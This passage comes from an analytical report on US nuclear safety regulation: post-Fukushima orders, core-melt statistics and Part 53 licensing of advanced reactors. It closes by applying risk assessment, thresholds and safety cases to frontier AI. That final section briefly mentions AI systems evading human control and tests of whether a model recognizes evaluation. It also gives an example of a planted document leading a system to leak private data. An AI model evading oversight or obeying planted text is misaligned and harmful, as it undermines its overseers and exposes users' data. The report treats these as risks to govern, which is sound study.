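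The two findings can both be true if adequate protection depends on how long a danger lasts. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an extreme event melting its core. Over the nearly five years before the deadline, the chance is about one in 2,000. Over another 25 years of operation, it is about one in 400. A regulator could reasonably accept the first risk but not the second.

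The risk is higher for the whole fleet. The 104 American reactors would together run for about 500 reactor-years before the deadline, so at the same rate the chance of a core melt at one of them would be roughly 5 percent.

The staff's wording would have redefined adequate protection, so the NRC could have said that the plants met the old standard and now had to meet a stricter one. Ostendorff's wording kept the standard and declared the equipment necessary to meet it, which implied that the existing measures had fallen short of what the law required over the long term. The NRC answered that new information had changed its judgment. An undefined standard is meant to allow such changes, but outsiders cannot check whether a plant was adequately safe just before the information arrived.

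The Commission never adopted the task force's broader scheme. In 2014 it declined to create a new category for extended design-basis events and closed that recommendation. It had already agreed that adequate protection required some severe-accident equipment, but it did not adopt a general method for deciding what equipment was required.

### The dispute over filtered vents

The 2012 vent order was mainly intended to prevent core damage. By releasing steam early, operators could lower the pressure and pump in water. Opening the vent after the core had melted would also release radioactive material. In Mark I and Mark II plants, a large pool of water inside the containment would trap some of it, and a filter on the vent could trap more. Sweden, Germany, France and Switzerland had installed filters at their reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear challenged the order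 because it did not require filters (*Groups challenge insufficiency of NRC Post Fukushima Orders*).

On November 26, 2012 (Kearney, 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*), the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a proposal that recommended filtered vents. The staff estimated that a filtered vent would cost about $15 million per reactor, and an unfiltered vent that could work during a severe accident about $2 million. It conceded that the benefits it could express in dollars did not cover the cost of the filter.

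A simple calculation shows why the filter had trouble passing the test. If a reactor suffers core damage once in 50,000 years and has 25 years left to run, the chance that it will ever need the filter is

25 × 1/50,000 = 1/2,000

To be worth $15 million, the filter would have to prevent harm worth at least

$15 million × 2,000 = $30 billion

in that one accident, before any discount for the delay. If core damage is ten times as frequent, $3 billion is enough. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at about 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion, but that figure covers three melted reactors and includes cleanup inside the plant, which a filter could not have avoided.

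The staff argued that the commissioners should also consider factors the calculation left out. Mark I and Mark II containments were more likely than others to fail in a severe accident, and nobody could predict their behavior with confidence. A filter would reduce a release even if the estimates of accident frequency were wrong. The staff concluded that a filter was justified once these benefits to defense in depth were included. Clifford Beck had made a similar argument for containment in the 1960s, when General Electric wanted to rely on emergency cooling instead.

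On March 19, 2013, the commissioners declined to order filters. They required vents that could withstand the heat, pressure, hydrogen and radiation from a damaged core. They also told the staff to develop a rule on limiting releases, which owners might meet with filters or other methods, and to write a separate paper on how far the staff could rely on benefits it had not quantified. The new order, issued in June, covered 31 reactors, according to *US Orders Additional Improvements To BWR Containment Venting Systems* (Dalton, 2013).

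In August 2015 the commissioners abandoned the planned rule as well. Further analysis had indicated that the risk of cancer near the plants was already far below the safety goals' limit. That limit was a poor test of a filter because it does not cover contaminated land. The filter had also failed the cost-benefit analysis, which was a fairer test because it included property damage. But that result depended on the estimated frequency of core damage, the figure the staff trusted least.

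The commissioners had good reason to worry about counting unquantified benefits. If the staff could invoke defense in depth whenever a proposal failed the cost-benefit test, the test would not limit what they could require. But excluding those benefits lets a doubtful estimate of accident frequency decide the outcome. The NRC could have taken a middle course by stating how large an error in the estimate would reverse the decision, then judging whether an error that large was plausible. In the example above, a filter that prevented $10 billion of harm would be worth buying if core damage were three times as frequent as assumed.

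### The 2019 rule

The 2012 orders modified the licenses of particular plants. To apply their requirements generally, including to future plants, the NRC had to write a rule. By the end of 2016 the staff had prepared a final draft, most of which repeated the order on portable equipment.

In 2015 the commissioners had already rejected the task force's proposal to require guidelines for operators to use after core damage, so those guidelines remained voluntary. On January 24, 2019, they voted three to two to cut the staff's draft much further, dropping requirements for drills and for emergency plans covering several reactors at once. Since 2012 owners had been recalculating flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and many had found that their plants could face larger floods than the original designers had assumed. In the most disputed cut, the majority removed the staff's requirement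 that the portable equipment work under the recalculated conditions.

Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that owners would have to protect their emergency equipment only against outdated hazard estimates. The majority answered that the NRC was already reviewing the new hazards plant by plant and could order changes where needed. The majority also believed that a general requirement had not met the conditions of the backfit rule.

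The majority's approach avoids imposing the same requirement on plants that a larger flood would not harm, and many owners had already adapted their plans to the new figures. However, a voluntary measure is easier to withdraw than a legal requirement. Baran's objection also concerned the cause of the Fukushima accident. The portable equipment is supposed to protect a plant when a flood exceeds the original estimate, and it cannot do that if the flood destroys it.

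The NRC published the final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, in August 2019. The rule's estimated cost was about $141 million in present value, although owners had already done most of the work under the orders.

### Predicted and observed core melts

Fukushima also provided new evidence about how often cores melt. By the end of 2019, the world's power reactors had run for about 18,300 reactor-years, about 4,500 of them in the United States. Three accidents had involved large-scale melting, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and together they destroyed five reactor cores.

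The simplest estimate divides the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. Because there have been so few accidents, chance could have made their number much higher or lower. The last column gives a 95 percent range for the underlying rate, assuming that accidents are independent and the rate is constant.

| What is counted | Observed rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents worldwide | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
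| Five reactors worldwide | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,600 |
| One accident in the United States | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 800 |

All three observed rates are higher than the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, but all three ranges include it. At the benchmark rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide by 2019 is 1.8, and the chance of three or more is about 28 percent. At Rasmussen's central estimate of one in 20,000, that chance falls to about 7 percent. One accident in the United States alone would be unsurprising at either rate.

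The record is harder to reconcile with the lowest estimates. In 1990 analysts estimated the frequency of core damage from internal causes at Peach Bottom, another plant with a Mark I containment, at 4 or 5 in a million a year. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the chance of three accidents by 2019 would have been about one in 8,000. But the estimate excluded floods and earthquakes, and nobody claimed that every reactor was as safe as Peach Bottom.

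Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from these few events. Lelieveld and colleagues' *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (2012) counted the four reactors that melted at Chernobyl and Fukushima and calculated about one meltdown per 3,600 reactor-years, which it rounded to one per 5,000. Kaiser's *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants after Fukushima* (2012) counted three accidents and estimated 21 per 100,000 reactor-years, with a range from 4 to 62, which it found compatible with a risk assessment of a typical German reactor. Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) concluded that the record ruled out the industry's predictions with very high confidence. The disagreement is partly about which prediction to test. Three accidents are too few to distinguish one per 10,000 reactor-years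 from one per 5,000, but they are strong evidence against one per million for the reactors that have operated.

One objection to all such counts is that they combine very different reactors. American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design, and the reactor lacked a containment like those at American plants. Leaving it out lowers the count to two accidents, but the analyst must then also leave out the reactor-years of similar reactors. A broader definition raises the count. Including Fermi 1, where fuel also melted in 1966, would double the American rate to one in 2,250.

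Another is that the industry has learned from its accidents, so a lifetime average overstates the present danger. The American record partly supports this. From Three Mile Island to the end of 2019, American plants ran for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. If severe core damage had stayed as frequent as even Oak Ridge's revised estimates for the 1970s, the expected number of accidents would have been between 5 and 14, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 percent. Either the plants had become much safer or the original estimate was too high. But this record shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate was below about one core melt per 1,300 reactor-years, which is not enough to confirm that American plants meet the benchmark.

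Learning from an accident elsewhere also depends on recognizing that a similar one could happen at home. Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), gave recent experience more weight than older experience. In their model, the accident caused a tenfold increase in the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year. A method that reacts so strongly to one event is useful for detecting change, but its estimates are unstable.

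One tsunami disabled all three reactors that melted at Fukushima, so counting them as three independent events exaggerates the evidence about how often such accidents begin, while counting them as one accident understates the damage. For example, two sites might each have three reactors, each with a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year. If the reactors at the first site fail separately, it would average three accidents in 10,000 years, each involving one core. If those at the second always fail together, it would average one accident in the same period, involving all three cores. Both sites meet the benchmark equally well, but an emergency crew at the second would have to deal with three melting cores at once.

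## Reactors of new kinds: licensing designs with little operating history, 2019 to 2026

The NRC had developed its rules, including those it revised after Fukushima, around water-cooled reactors, the only kind then producing commercial power in the United States. Several companies were by then designing reactors cooled by helium gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. The NRC's *Part 53*, an introduction to the rule it later wrote for such designs, cites the agency's 2012 statement to Congress that its safety philosophy applied to every reactor but its detailed requirements "clearly focus on the current fleet".

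### Accidents without a large pipe break

The AEC's worst-case accident began with a broken pipe that let high-pressure water escape as steam. Liquid sodium coolant boils at about 1,620°F, far above the reactor's operating temperature, so designers can keep it near atmospheric pressure in a large tank. A leak would not empty the tank in seconds, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

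Helium coolant cannot boil away. Many gas-cooled designs use grains of fuel with ceramic coatings, which hold in fission products at temperatures that would destroy zirconium tubes. These reactors have no such tubes, so the cladding limits in section 50.46 cannot be applied to them. Their designers worry more about air or water getting into the hot graphite core. In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is a liquid dissolved in the coolant. The NRC concedes that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for these reactors, in which case its benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years cannot be used for them.

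An applicant could ask for an exemption from each rule that did not fit its reactor. Exemptions would remove unnecessary requirements, but they would not establish which accidents the plant should be designed to survive.

Operating experience was of limited help. The country had run Fermi 1 and one sizable helium-cooled commercial plant, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, which operated from 1979 to 1989 and had repeated trouble with water leaking into the reactor. Oak Ridge ran a small molten salt reactor for four years in the 1960s. Government test reactors and foreign plants provide more data, but much of it concerns older equipment. Suppose that pumps of a new design have run for a total of 60 years without seizing. By the 3/n rule, analysts can be 95 percent confident only that such a pump seizes less than once every 20 years on average. They have to supplement the operating record with laboratory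 tests, data from other industries, and their own judgment.

### The frequency-consequence target

The industry's answer was to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to choose the accidents. Southern Company, a utility, led the project with money from the Department of Energy. Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* describes the risk assessment as a key element of the new method. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published the result as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), usually called NEI 18-04. In 2020 the NRC endorsed a revised version as one acceptable method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

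Designers begin the probabilistic risk assessment while they can still change the plant's design. They group similar accident sequences into families and sort the families by frequency. For each family, they estimate the dose a person at the plant's boundary would receive over 30 days and compare it with a target that depends on the family's frequency.

| Class of event | Frequency per plant-year | Dose target at the boundary |
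|---|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrence | More than 1 in 100 | 1 rem, or less if the event is more frequent than 1 in 10 |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | Rises from 25 to 750 rem |

On a graph, these targets form a line that resembles the one Farmer drew in 1967 and bends the same way. In the last row, the permitted dose grows 30-fold while the frequency has to fall 200-fold. A dose of 750 rem would almost certainly be fatal, so the guidance treats the line as a design aid, not as a statement of what the public should accept.

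Frequencies are per plant-year rather than per reactor-year, so if one flood disables three reactors at a site, the analyst counts a single event and adds up the releases. The old benchmark for core damage did not distinguish between an accident at one reactor and an accident at several.

### One leak, followed through the method

*Modular High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor* (Christensen, 2021) outlines how the method applies to a helium-cooled design. The following example uses invented numbers for such a plant. A small leak in the helium circuit occurs once in 50 years, and the reactor always shuts down. An electrically powered system then removes the decay heat, but it fails once in 20 demands. If it fails, air flowing naturally past the reactor vessel can carry the heat away. This passive system has no pumps, and the designers estimate that it fails once in 1,000 demands.

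| After the leak | Frequency per plant-year | Class | Dose | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cooling works | about 1 in 53 | Anticipated occurrence | 0.01 rem | 1 rem |
| Electric cooling fails, air cooling works | 1 in 1,000 | Design-basis event | 0.5 rem | 5 rem |
| Both fail | 1 in 1 million | Beyond-design-basis event | 40 rem | about 480 rem |

The target in the second row lies halfway between 1 and 25 rem on the logarithmic scale that the method uses:

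√(1 × 25) = 5 rem

All three sequences meet their targets. The designers next decide which equipment the plant depends on. In the second row, the electric system has already failed, and if air cooling failed too, the dose would be 40 rem instead of 0.5. The designers therefore classify the air cooling as safety-related and apply the strictest quality requirements to it. The electric system provides a second means of cooling, so it can go in a middle category that gets some special treatment.

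The designers then do a calculation similar to the AEC's. They assume that the leak happens and that only safety-related equipment works, make pessimistic assumptions about the rest, and show that the dose stays below 25 rem. They also add up the risks of all the sequences and compare the totals with the two quantitative health objectives (QHOs), because many sequences could each pass and together still make the plant too dangerous.

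The last step is to check defense in depth, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* treats as a separate evaluation. Reviewers ask whether the plant relies too heavily on one feature and what would happen if the analysis were wrong.

In this example, overlooking a cause that could disable both cooling systems matters far more than underestimating how often the air cooling fails. Nobody could run the 3,000 tests of the air cooling needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, but about 75 successful tests would support a rate of one in 25. If that were the true rate, the third sequence would occur once in 25,000 years and its target would fall to about 45 rem, which it would still meet. But if one leak in 100 damaged both cooling systems, both would fail once in 5,000 years. The sequence would then become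 a design-basis event with a target of about 15 rem, and a dose of 40 rem would exceed it.

The result also depends on how analysts group sequences. If they split the second row into ten equally likely leaks of different sizes, each would have a frequency of one in 10,000 and a target of 25 rem instead of 5. The guidance groups similar sequences to prevent this, but a reviewer has to judge what counts as similar.

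Frequency estimates for the rarest class of events are the hardest to defend. In 1990 the NRC cautioned readers of its five-plant study about core damage estimates below one in 100,000 per year, even though those reactors had decades of operating data behind them. NEI 18-04 has designers of reactors with little operating history classify events with frequencies as low as one in 2 million per year. As with earlier PRAs, the results are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk.

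### What Part 53 requires

A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, required the NRC to write a licensing framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the commissioners affirmed the rule, 10 CFR Part 53, on March 25, 2026, more than a year before the deadline. It took effect on April 29, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Applicants may still use the older rules, Parts 50 and 52.

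Much of Part 53 follows the industry's method. Applicants identify accident sequences ranging from "anticipated" to "very unlikely", classify equipment by its importance and analyze at least one design-basis accident. In *Navigating Nuclear*, a lawyer's review of the rule, Campbell (2026) writes that PRA is largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it also informs emergency and security planning.

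The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* requires applicants to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination of the two, and to update the analysis at least every five years. The NRC added the alternatives after companies objected to the draft. They may be most useful for simple, very small reactors, for which a full PRA could be expensive and reveal little.

The NRC also kept the design-basis accident. The dose to a person at the exclusion boundary must not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period. This is the same figure as the 1962 whole-body limit, but it now includes the dose from radioactive material taken into the body. One commenter complained that federal guidance recommends sheltering or evacuating people at 1 to 5 rem, and proposed a limit of 10 rem. The NRC answered, as the AEC had, that the 25 rem figure was meant for judging designs and was not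 an acceptable dose for the public.

Part 53 drops the single-failure rule. The NRC explains that the rule applies regardless of how much a component matters to the plant's safety, and that risk evaluations, defense in depth and monitoring can replace it. There is a good argument for this in a reactor cooled by natural air flow, where blocked ducts are a greater concern than a broken pump. But the rule can be applied without failure data, and the NRC has made it optional for the reactors that have the least data.

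Section 53.250 of the new rule requires defense in depth to make up for uncertainties in knowledge, models and equipment. For accidents other than design-basis accidents, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust". This requirement is broader than the single-failure rule because it covers human actions. It is also less precise, and the NRC will have to decide in each case how much protection is enough.

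### The health objectives and the legal standard

Early drafts of Part 53 included the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) in the rule, which would have turned the 1986 aims into licensing requirements. In March 2024 the commissioners told the staff to remove them. The final text, titled *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR, requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but it gives no numerical values.

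The NRC still names the QHOs as one acceptable way to meet the requirement, but applicants may propose another measure with its own objective. A designer of a molten salt reactor could, for example, limit the frequency of a release of a given size instead of the frequency of core damage.

Commenters with otherwise differing views objected to this flexibility. One company argued that the NRC had taken years to develop its own measures, so no applicant could develop one and get it approved during a single license review. It predicted that most applicants would fall back on the QHOs. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the vague wording would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter called the requirement a "back-door" attempt to keep the QHOs. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety and that it would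 issue further guidance.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has the stronger argument here. If applicants may choose both the measure and the objective, two plants can pass different tests, and the public will have trouble comparing them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports new reactors, wanted the measure to show that plants licensed under Part 53 would be as safe overall as existing plants that meet the safety goals. A common measure would make that much easier to show.

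The legal standard has not changed. Congress left section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act in place, and Part 53 keeps the two findings required by the older rules, on safety and on compliance. Several industry commenters wanted the section on risk measures to refer directly to adequate protection. The NRC refused, saying that it does not define the phrase through any single requirement. Part 53 also keeps the presumption from Parts 50 and 52 that a plant is adequately safe if it meets the rules as a whole, but it lets an applicant help set the criteria its plant must meet.

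### Executive Order 14300

The NRC had been working on Part 53 for years when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. The order called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. It also called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months of an application. NRC officials expect Part 53 to meet that second deadline and perhaps to halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

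The largest licensing proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July 2026. It would revise the older rules and amend Part 53, which was then about three months old. It responds to the order's instruction to set "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Draft guidance would sort events into those a plant must be designed for and those beyond the design basis.

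A published threshold partly answers Farmer's complaint that the AEC called accidents incredible without saying how improbable they had to be. It would let critics check the agency's decisions. But an accident's estimated probability can rest on much weaker data than the threshold suggests, especially for a reactor that nobody has built.

Other parts of the proposal would:

- let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without asking for an exemption;
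- let owners use risk estimates to show that a change to a plant adds no more than a minimal risk;
- allow construction to begin, under certain conditions, once the NRC has accepted an application for review;
- allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justifies it.

The NRC estimated that the proposal would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $802 million after discounting at 7 percent a year. The public had 45 days to comment. The proposal does not bind anyone until the commissioners adopt a final version, which is due by late November 2026 under the order's timetable.

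At about the time it issued Part 53, the NRC also proposed a rule for reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had already authorized or tested, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rule would let applicants use the departments' earlier work in defined circumstances.

Regulators of new designs lack test results from real reactors, and LOFT showed how much one good experiment can settle. Such results are weaker evidence about rare accidents. If ten demonstration reactors each ran for two years without an accident, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that accidents happened less than once in about seven reactor-years. An earlier authorization is even weaker evidence, because it records another agency's judgment, and the Energy Department is also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

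The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires a plant that already meets the legal dose limits to reduce exposure further where it reasonably can. The draft of Part 53 applied this principle to radioactive discharges, but Campbell notes that the final rule requires only a program to control and monitor them. The NRC has since proposed to remove the principle from its general radiation rules as well. That change mainly concerns routine exposure, and the legal dose limits still apply to plants licensed under Part 53.

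### The first permits

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, nearly all applicants for new reactors in early 2025 were planning to use the older rules. The NRC issued the first construction permits for new designs before Part 53 took effect, and the companies used very different methods to get them.

In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its developer, Kairos Power, analyzed a single "maximum hypothetical accident", which assumed a deliberately pessimistic release much like the one the AEC had used in 1962. This approach suits a small reactor if the worst-case dose is low, because nobody has to estimate how likely the accident is.

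TerraPower used NEI 18-04 for its commercial sodium-cooled Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC's staff finished the safety review in December 2025, and the commissioners authorized the construction permit in early 2026. TerraPower must still complete the design and the PRA before it can get an operating license. The NRC has therefore allowed construction before answering every safety question, as the AEC did with Fermi 1.

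The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that Natrium would not have a conventional containment building. The plant relies instead on "functional containment", a set of barriers that together limit a release. TerraPower argues that low-pressure sodium cannot burst a building as steam can, and that it traps some fission products. These are real advantages, but Clifford Beck's argument from the 1960s still applies, because a strong building could protect people in an accident that the designers had not foreseen.

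### Flexibility and independent review

Supporters say the old rules made applicants spend time and money on problems their reactors did not have. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls this mismatch a persistent source of delay and uncertainty. One commenter on the rule claimed that NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, had spent more than half a billion dollars on licensing. The NRC maintains that it has changed how applicants show safety, not the level of safety they must reach, and that new plants should pose a risk similar to or lower than that of existing ones.

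There is a strong case against forcing unsuitable rules on new designs, and even careful critics of the NRC have little reason to want a cladding limit for a reactor without cladding. It is harder to decide who will check an applicant's analysis. An inspector can check compliance with a rule that requires two pumps by counting them, but a reviewer judging an applicant's own risk measure, accident list and equipment classes has to understand the plant almost as well as its designers do.

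The executive order may make such reviewers scarcer. It called for staff reductions as part of a reorganization, though it allowed the staff who license new reactors to grow. Critics also worry about the departure of experienced staff since the start of 2025. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which raised doubts about whether the remaining commissioners could refuse an application that the White House favored.

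The order also cut the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to the minimum the law requires and restricted its reviews to "novel or noteworthy" issues. Campbell notes that Part 53 no longer sends renewals of design certifications to the committee. That change alone should do little harm, since a first-of-a-kind reactor would still count as novel. But the ACRS found the weak point in Fermi 1's application, and warned about molten cores and failed scrams, when the agency or the industry was more confident. Reviewers who are free to disagree are one of the few checks on a new reactor before it starts up, because there is so little operating experience to correct a mistaken analysis.

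## Applying the nuclear methods to frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers and developers warn that such systems could evade human control, attack critical infrastructure or help someone acquire a biological weapon. None of these catastrophes has happened, so nobody can calculate their frequency from past events. Researchers, companies and legislators have therefore borrowed methods from nuclear safety, including PRA, numerical limits on risk and defense in depth.

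### Listing hazards and scoring them

Rasmussen's team began by locating all the radioactive material in a plant. An AI system has no such inventory, so Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, begin with four aspects of the system and its surroundings:

- its capabilities, such as planning;
- its knowledge of dangerous fields, such as biology or computer security;
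- its "affordances", meaning the tools and access that let it act;
- the parts of society or nature where harm could occur.

Assessors take each aspect in turn, suppose it reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They can then examine pairs of aspects, since knowledge of computer security, for example, is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network. They look for harm both from systems that fail at a task and from systems that succeed at something nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the unwanted successes to cause more harm.

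Next, the assessors trace paths from the system to the harm. They work forward from a capability to what it could lead to, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm to what would have to happen first, as in a fault tree. In one of the researchers' examples, an outsider plants a misleading document among the files a system consults. The system reads the document, later acts on it, and sends private data to someone who should not have it.

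The assessors then give each path a severity level and a likelihood level. Each likelihood level normally covers a factor of ten, because the researchers think a narrower range would be false precision for events without precedent. A table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of the table for a one-year assessment appears below.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level at a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk level at a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
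|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tragic | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe | 700 | 4 | 5 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 6 | 7 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 8 | 8 |

To estimate the chance, assessors split a path into steps. Suppose there is 1 chance in 5 that a model can help with a certain attack, 1 in 10 that someone then tries it within the year, and 1 in 50 that the attempt kills at least 40,000 people. The result is

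1/5 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/2,500

which gives a risk level of 5. Test results can inform individual steps. If testers posing as attackers get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, for example, the assessors can use that figure as partial evidence.

A nuclear PRA adds up the risk from all the accident sequences, but this method's summary for an AI system gives only the highest risk level found for any single path. If ten separate paths each had a chance of 1 in 2,500, the total would be about 1 in 250, which corresponds to level 6, but the summary would still show level 5. A second table counts the paths at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem. Reporting the maximum makes the worst danger easy to see, but the result can't be used to check a limit on total risk.

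Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on expert judgment, that other assessors may not reproduce them, and that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to validate. They released the method as an early spreadsheet, still in initial user testing. They defend its breadth by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the ranking of dangers is probably more useful than the scores.

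### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

A risk estimate can settle a decision only if someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. In 2023 the UK government published guidance that described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if they lacked the safeguards to match. At a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They could define this point by a model's capabilities instead of by an estimate of risk.

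Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) opened a more detailed debate about numerical limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which compared three measures. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that should trigger stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm. For example, it might cap how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

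"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" considered risk thresholds the most principled of the three types of threshold, but AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide cases. It proposed setting a risk threshold first and working backward from it. Analysts would map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, then find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Companies would then mainly check capabilities in daily decisions. The NRC did something similar when it used core damage frequency as a simpler substitute for its health objectives.

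Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing a risk threshold behind them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organization METR, traces the idea of such policies to 2023 and counts twelve examples. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing paths to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number, much as Congress did not define "adequate". By August 2026, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

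The laws also avoid numerical limits on probability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and places stricter duties on the developers of such models. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they analyze risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and report the results. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Letting developers choose the criteria raises the same difficulty as Part 53, because two models can pass different tests.

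California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the technology site TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, but its standard for likelihood requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models and risks subject to the California and European rules.

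*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national requirements, also based on capabilities. Even with disclosure rules, outsiders may be unable to check what companies report. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation and liability rules drawn partly from nuclear energy, because secrecy makes it hard to verify a developer's claims or decide who should pay for harm.

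### Safety cases before further training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A developer might claim, for example, that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a certain harm, and support the claim with tests. Or it might claim that monitors would catch an attempt to cause that harm. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately.

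On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this goal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behavior.

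OpenAI's guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes tamper-proof records of what agents do and tests of whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

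*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines rightly apply the idea earlier, because an AI model can already take actions during training, and a review at release comes too late to address some of the danger. By contrast, when the AEC let a company start building Fermi 1 before settling the safety questions, the unfinished plant could not release fission products because it held no fuel.

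The veto is a real constraint, but the managers who hold it work for the company that wants to train the model. The ACRS was useful because its members reached their conclusions independently of the applicant and the AEC's staff. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that in any safety case, a developer may define the operating context so narrowly that it leaves out important risks, and a single false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

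### What a 0.1 percent limit would require

The NRC's first health objective allows a nuclear plant to add 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of accidental death, or about 5 in 10 million per year. A reactor's neighbors are few, but a widely used AI system could endanger everyone. Applied to all 340 million Americans, the same individual risk would permit an average of

340 million × 5/10 million = 170 deaths a year

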